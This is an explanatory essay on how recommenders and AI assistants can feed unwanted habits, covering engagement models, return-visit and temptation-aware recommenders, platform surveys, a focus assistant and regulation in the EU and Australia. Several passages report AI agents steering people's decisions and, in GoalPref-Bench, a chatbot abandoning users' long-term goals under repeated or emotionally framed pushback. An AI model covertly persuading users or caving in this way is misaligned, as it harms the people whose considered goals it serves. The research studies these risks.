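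A chatbot may also reinforce the views its users already hold. Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask about the 2026 midterm elections with the chatbot's memory on and off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that answers with memory on leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the lean was 0.08 when the researchers repeated the test after the election, and that this result could have been chance. The researchers measured the slant of the answers, not its effect on readers.

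These are good reasons to doubt that today's chatbots are covertly changing people's political views, but they are less reassuring about an assistant that learns which users are susceptible. If 2% of people were susceptible and covert persuasion changed the minds of half of them, the average would move by 1 percentage point. Nothing suggests that this happened in the experiment, but such a small average change doesn't rule it out.

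People may also be easier to influence when they have no firm opinion and are relying on an assistant. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a farm programme with the help of an AI agent. For each of four decisions about method, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Those who already had a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, so ordinary assistants may have less influence. The agents also gave honest arguments, and following good advice is not a sign of manipulation.

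Habits also differ from opinions in that a nudge can change what someone does without having a lasting effect. After eight weeks with an assistant that offers cigarettes at the right moment each night, the smoker could be smoking more but think just as badly of smoking as before. A survey of attitudes would find no change. Repetition could still have a lasting effect where argument did not, since Allcott and colleagues found that a few weeks of different behaviour can alter later use.

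To measure this, researchers could ask people how they want to spend their time and money before giving them an assistant, then randomly vary whether the assistant learns from their responses to its nudges. Months later, they would compare people's behaviour and wishes with the original answers. If people's behaviour no longer matched wishes they still held, the assistant would have failed them. If their wishes had changed too, the researchers would face the same question as Alice's assistant, and would need to know how the change came about before judging it.

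## What it takes to help without feeding unwanted habits

A platform can feed an unwanted habit even if its only aim is to make users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a model of someone scrolling through a feed to show how this happens. As in the dual-system model of the dieter, the person has an impulsive self, system 1, and a reflective self, system 2. Both take part in every session, but the platform observes only its length.

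### Two selves in one session

The model has four parameters:

- **p**, or moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the person goes on to the next item without thinking.
- **q**, or span, is the probability that system 2 is still interested after an item.
- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time an item takes.

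System 2 decides whether to open the app at all. After that, it can stop the session only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. Its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and it gains v − W from each. The person then views another p/(1 − p) items on impulse. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each uses up time worth W. On average, therefore,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

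utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, system 2 stays away from the app and both figures are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and the platform tries two changes to its feed. One makes the items harder to resist, and the other keeps them interesting for longer.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
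| Harder to resist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by half, but the first costs the user three points and the second gains them three.

Moreishness (p) and lasting interest (q) cannot be distinguished even from the full spread of session lengths, because they affect it in the same way. A feed with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 produces the same mix of short and long sessions as one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If each item is worth 4 points, the user gets 14 points per session on average from the first feed and 2 from the second.

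If the platform keeps making the feed harder to resist, sessions grow to ten items, at which point the user gains nothing from them. Any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero without warning.

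Moreish content is not always bad, since what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Engagement can also be misleading when temptation plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap might value the time each video takes at 1 point. Two clear videos worth 4 points each would then give them a net gain of 6. A drawn-out series of ten videos worth 1.2 points each would keep them watching five times as long for a net gain of only 2.

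Like the model of the dieter, this one assumes that only system 2's utility counts. A person who thinks an hour of silly videos is a good end to the day would disagree.

### Telling the two kinds of feed apart

Predicting behaviour more accurately will not separate impulses from considered preferences, and may favour the impulses. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are faster, more frequent and more similar across people. A system trained to predict behaviour therefore learns most about impulsive reactions.

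Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining engagement data with small amounts of other evidence. A platform could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. In their model, if the user's deliberate interest (system 2) tends to last longer than the impulse to keep scrolling, satisfaction eventually rises with session length. If the impulse tends to last longer, satisfaction eventually falls. A platform that sees satisfaction rise and then fall can conclude that its content is valuable but hard to put down.

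It could also interrupt people and see who leaves. Suppose one item in ten is a suggestion to take a break, and these suggestions have no value or appeal but take as long as any other item. People now respond differently to the two altered feeds, which looked identical before.

| Feed | Posts viewed without breaks | Posts viewed with breaks | Utility without breaks | Utility with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
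| Harder to resist | 9 | 7.3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Interesting for longer | 9 | 8.7 | 7 | 6.3 |

Breaks help on the first feed because they give users a chance to decide, using system 2, to leave. On the second feed, breaks mostly waste users' time. Autoplay should have the opposite effect to breaks, since it gives users fewer chances to make that decision. If turning autoplay on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

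Users can easily scroll past a break, but they may learn to do so automatically, and then the break no longer gives system 2 a chance to decide. In an experiment, time limits that people set for themselves reduced their social media use, even though many people extended the limits. Kleinberg and colleagues derived their proposed tests from their model and did not try them on real users.

### Counting return visits

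Another way to estimate value is to look at whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who worked at Meta, assume that moreish content draws people back only briefly, while useful content draws them back for longer. Their model is a *Hawkes process*, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (m × β₁ × e^(−β₁t) + u × β₂ × e^(−β₂t))

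Here t is the time since the session, m is the number of extra visits the session prompts by being moreish, and u is the number it prompts by being useful. The effect of moreishness fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0.1, with time measured in days. A session of celebrity arguments has m = 0.5 and u = 0.05, and a Spanish lesson has m = 0.05 and u = 0.5. Immediately afterwards, the arguments raise the visit rate by about 1 a day and the lesson raises it by 0.15. Three days later, the arguments add 0.006 and the lesson adds 0.037, about six times as much. Across many sessions, the timing of visits shows which kind of content has the lasting effect.

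Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data of this kind identifies both effects. In simulations, recommending items by estimated usefulness gave users much more utility than maximising engagement did. These simulations show that the method works if the assumption about fading is right, but they don't test that assumption, because the simulated users behaved as the model assumes.

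The assumption fails for long-lasting habits. If someone has bought cigarettes every day for twenty years, this method would treat their return visits as evidence that the cigarettes are useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction. The method can also undervalue things that people need only once, such as an app that helps a smoker quit for good and is then no longer needed. And a person who comes back every day but wishes they didn't can tell the system so only by staying away.

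### Recommending to someone who is tempted

Even if a recommender knew exactly what was good for its users, recommending it might not help them, because they might not act on the recommendation. One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

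Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build this experience into a model. Each item has some *enrichment*, which is what the user really wants from it, and some *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever available option has the highest score on

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The available options include something outside the platform. The recommender's aim is to maximise the enrichment of what the person ends up doing, on or off the platform.

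Suppose λ is 0.5. One evening, the user's alternative is scrolling through another app, with enrichment 1 and temptation 10. Another evening, it is revising for an exam, with enrichment 10 and temptation 1. Both alternatives score 5.5.

| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Score | Enrichment gained if the alternative is scrolling | Enrichment gained if the alternative is revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
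| Serious documentary | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| History comedy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The comedy is the best recommendation when the user's alternative is scrolling, because they would ignore the documentary and open the other app. If the alternative is revising, the recommender should suggest nothing, or something the user will turn down. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best recommendation for each round separately is optimal overall, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative is currently available.

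The method estimates enrichment by comparing choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it. In this example, the user is equally likely to choose the comedy or the gossip. But if the user rates them with a λ of 0.8, the comedy scores 6 and the gossip 3.6, which reveals the difference in enrichment. In simulations and on a public dataset of film ratings, the method did better than following choices alone or recommending only the most enriching items.

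The method serves the preferences users express in their ratings, and a user can correct it only by rating things differently. Like a watch list, ratings may reflect what someone admires more than what they enjoy. The recommender also needs information about what else the user might be doing, which is hard to get without intrusive monitoring. And a company that sells advertising has little reason to withhold recommendations from a student before an exam.

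Recommenders can also miss items that few people click but some people value highly. Suppose that 80 of 100 new users mainly want football highlights and the other 20 would get far more from chess lessons, but all of them will watch highlights if they see nothing else. A recommender that shows only highlights gets a click every time but no evidence of who would prefer chess. If it offers both in the first session, it loses a little engagement but can identify who wants the lessons and use that in every later session. This works only if those 20 users choose the lessons when they see them. If they want to learn chess but always give in to highlights, their clicks won't reflect what they want, and the recommender would have to ask them or offer the lessons at a calmer moment.

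A blunter approach is to have part of the system discourage long sessions. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender with two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation, and the other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged. When the recommender only maximised engagement, most simulated users who found nearly all the content addictive developed addiction-like behaviour. Adding the second module reduced this, but many users eventually left. Training both modules after every interaction kept more users at moderate use.

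That is encouraging for companies worried about losing users, but nobody has shown that real people would respond the same way. The design also assumes that long sessions are bad for everyone, so it would discourage someone from happily spending a Sunday watching chess lessons. The simulation did not include a setting that let users object.

### What platforms have learned from asking users

Large platforms already use evidence other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises public evidence and a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven platforms. Five of the seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" As in the proposal for the smart pantry, they predict everyone else's answers from a sample and include the predictions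 in the ranking.

The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when averaged over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

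Platforms also score posts for quality, using paid raters or software that detects things like clickbait. The evidence suggests that this harms platforms less than one might expect.

| Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and risen after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a test group | The group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but was less active after two years |
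| Facebook and Instagram gave test groups a mostly chronological feed in 2020 | Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months |
| Twitter kept a test group on a chronological feed | The group saw about 38% fewer posts a day |

The first two results suggest that a company can lose users by maximising engagement over a few weeks. Companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after experiments lasting one or two weeks, which is too short to detect this loss. The last two results show that abandoning engagement ranking greatly reduces use. Cunningham and colleagues give no revenue figures, but advertising income depends on attention, so a 20% fall in time spent would probably be expensive.

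These results also complicate the case for counting return visits. People on chronological feeds came back less often, and the difference persisted for months or years. Either users value engagement ranking more than its critics think, or returning is partly a habit that the ranking strengthens. Allcott and colleagues' evidence on habit formation makes the second explanation plausible, but the platforms' figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

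Surveys favour the opinions people form when they stop to consider a post they have just seen. The answers depend heavily on wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers, and few people rate a post below 4 out of 5 when asked whether it was worth their time. Choosing the question also gives the company some control over the result. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason, but it meant the survey partly served to justify what the company already wanted to do.

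Users who disagree with a ranking can use controls such as "see less like this", but on most platforms only a few per cent of people use any control beyond following accounts. Default settings make far more difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Because the gap is so large, neither figure reliably measures how many people want to see likes.

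There is also little evidence so far that better ranking makes people happier. Ranking experiments lasting one to six months have usually changed broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Platforms have had more success reducing specific problems, such as strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers.

### An assistant that asks before it watches

An assistant can ask someone at the start of a session what they want from it, instead of inferring this. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant called INA that does this for people working at a computer. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, the model compares a screenshot, the name of the application and any web address with the intention, and gives the activity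 a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the user seems distracted, INA shows a polite notification, which the user can dismiss. The user can also tell INA that it was wrong, and INA takes this into account in later judgements.

Ordinary blocking software can't do this, because the same website may be work or a distraction. One interviewee had to turn off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted even more time. In a test on about 77 hours of recorded computer use, INA correctly classified whether an activity matched the intention 88% of the time. However, the researchers made the off-task examples by pairing the activity from one session with the intention from another, and real distractions may be harder to recognise.

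Twenty-two people then used INA in a three-week study that also included a simple reminder and a version that only recorded activity. They spent an estimated 10.4% of their time off task with INA, compared with 16.6% with the simple reminder, and reported feeling more absorbed in what they were doing. This is good evidence that a stated intention can help people stay on task for a few weeks. But a language model estimated the time off task, so the result could partly reflect mistakes it shares with INA. Participants also complained about false alarms and the number of notifications.

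INA acts on the intention the user typed, and the user can easily override it by dismissing a notification, ending the session or entering a new intention. This makes it acceptable to people who dislike being blocked, but it offers little protection to someone who dismisses every reminder. It also doesn't check the intention against the user's other goals. A person who types "finish the report" at midnight will get help staying awake to finish it, even if they have promised themselves more sleep. An assistant that had worked out longer-term goals with the user could mention that promise, but it would have to decide when to do so.

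### Whether a chatbot sticks to the goal

When the assistant is a language model, users can also argue for what they want now. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench to study what happens when they do. In each of its 250 scenarios, something a person wants now conflicts with a long-term goal. In one, the person prefers extreme workouts but wants to avoid injury, which calls for building up gradually.

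In the test, one copy of the language model Qwen3 235B played the assistant and argued for the long-term goal, while another copy played the user and pushed back for ten rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant still supported the goal. The odds that the assistant sided with the immediate preference instead rose by a factor of about 1.4 with each round.

Giving the assistant a profile of the user did not by itself significantly change how often it gave way, but it gave way significantly more often when the user's arguments drew on invented personal experience. A smoker who says "I had an awful day and my brother is in hospital" may therefore be more likely to get a chatbot to approve of a cigarette than one who simply repeats the request. In a separate test with questions about personal advice, however, eight of nine models were more likely to challenge how the user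 had framed the problem when they had a profile of the user.

The ten-round test used only one model and no real people, so it is weak evidence about how often chatbots abandon their users' goals in practice. The instructions also allowed the assistant to reconsider its position, and some of its changes of mind may have been reasonable. For example, a person who says a training plan hurts their knee has given a good reason to drop it.

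Each GoalPref-Bench scenario also states that the user's long-term goal is genuine, which settles in advance whether to serve that goal or the user's immediate desire. A real assistant seldom knows whether the goal is genuine. If it never gave way, the user could not override it, and someone who had sensibly abandoned a goal would be lectured about it every day. One partial solution is for the assistant to reconsider when the user gives new information, but not when they only repeat the request. The smoker's brother being in hospital is new information, but it bears more on what kind of support the smoker needs that evening than on the goal of quitting. The assistant could ask directly whether they still want to quit, and then accept the answer.

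### What regulators are asking for

Some governments want to change the design of platforms instead of waiting for companies to infer what users want. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed the risks of these features or considered information about how long children use the apps at night.

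The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make recommendations depend less on engagement. Its finding is preliminary. It does not prejudge the outcome, and Meta can reply before the Commission decides (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*), although the headline of Moon (2026), *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, makes it sound final. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had made a similar preliminary finding about TikTok in February.

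Turning a feature off by default assumes that most people would not choose it after some thought. That assumption is reasonable for autoplay, which has the most effect when the viewer isn't making a decision. The figures on hidden likes suggest that many people would leave the new settings alone, so the change could have a large effect even if users could reverse it. It could fail if the apps kept asking people to turn the features back on. A rule about particular features also leaves companies free to invent others with the same effect.

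Australia's government has proposed letting social media users choose their feed. NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reports that platforms would have to notify new and existing users over 16 about their default feed. Users could choose personalised recommendations or posts from friends and creators they follow. Penalties could reach 109.2 million Australian dollars. The proposal is part of a Digital Duty of Care Bill, which was still a draft awaiting consultation when the government announced it on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026) reports that the White House has objected to it.

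The Australian plan takes no position on which feed is better for people. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said of those who want to doomscroll, "that's up to them." The plan respects people who like recommendations but relies on users to act. The EU has required large platforms to offer an opt-out since 2023, but analysts told The Straits Times that companies had got round the rule by making the option hard to find. A notification should make it easier to find. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had used prompts and similar techniques to increase use of its controls as much as tenfold.

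Even people who opt out may not get the feed they want. In the 2020 experiments, the mostly chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because they dropped the quality measures along with the engagement ranking. In Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, users slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking algorithm, except on politics. A choice between two feeds doesn't let people keep the recommendations they like and remove the ones they regret. A third option, ranked by what users say they want to see, would come closer to that.

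Regulators also have to decide how easily people should be able to change their settings. The Commission complained that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, by contrast, presented the ability to change one's choice of feed "over and over" as an advantage. If changes take effect immediately, someone who turned recommendations off on Sunday can turn them back on during a dull moment on Monday, so the setting reflects whatever they wanted most recently. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment avoided part of this problem because new limits took effect only the next day.

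A platform could offer the same delay for feeds. Users could turn recommendations off immediately, but turning them back on would take until the next morning. Anyone who didn't want the delay could decline it when they first chose their feed. Waiting for recommended videos does little harm, but an assistant that handles someone's money or medicines would need a faster way to override an earlier instruction.
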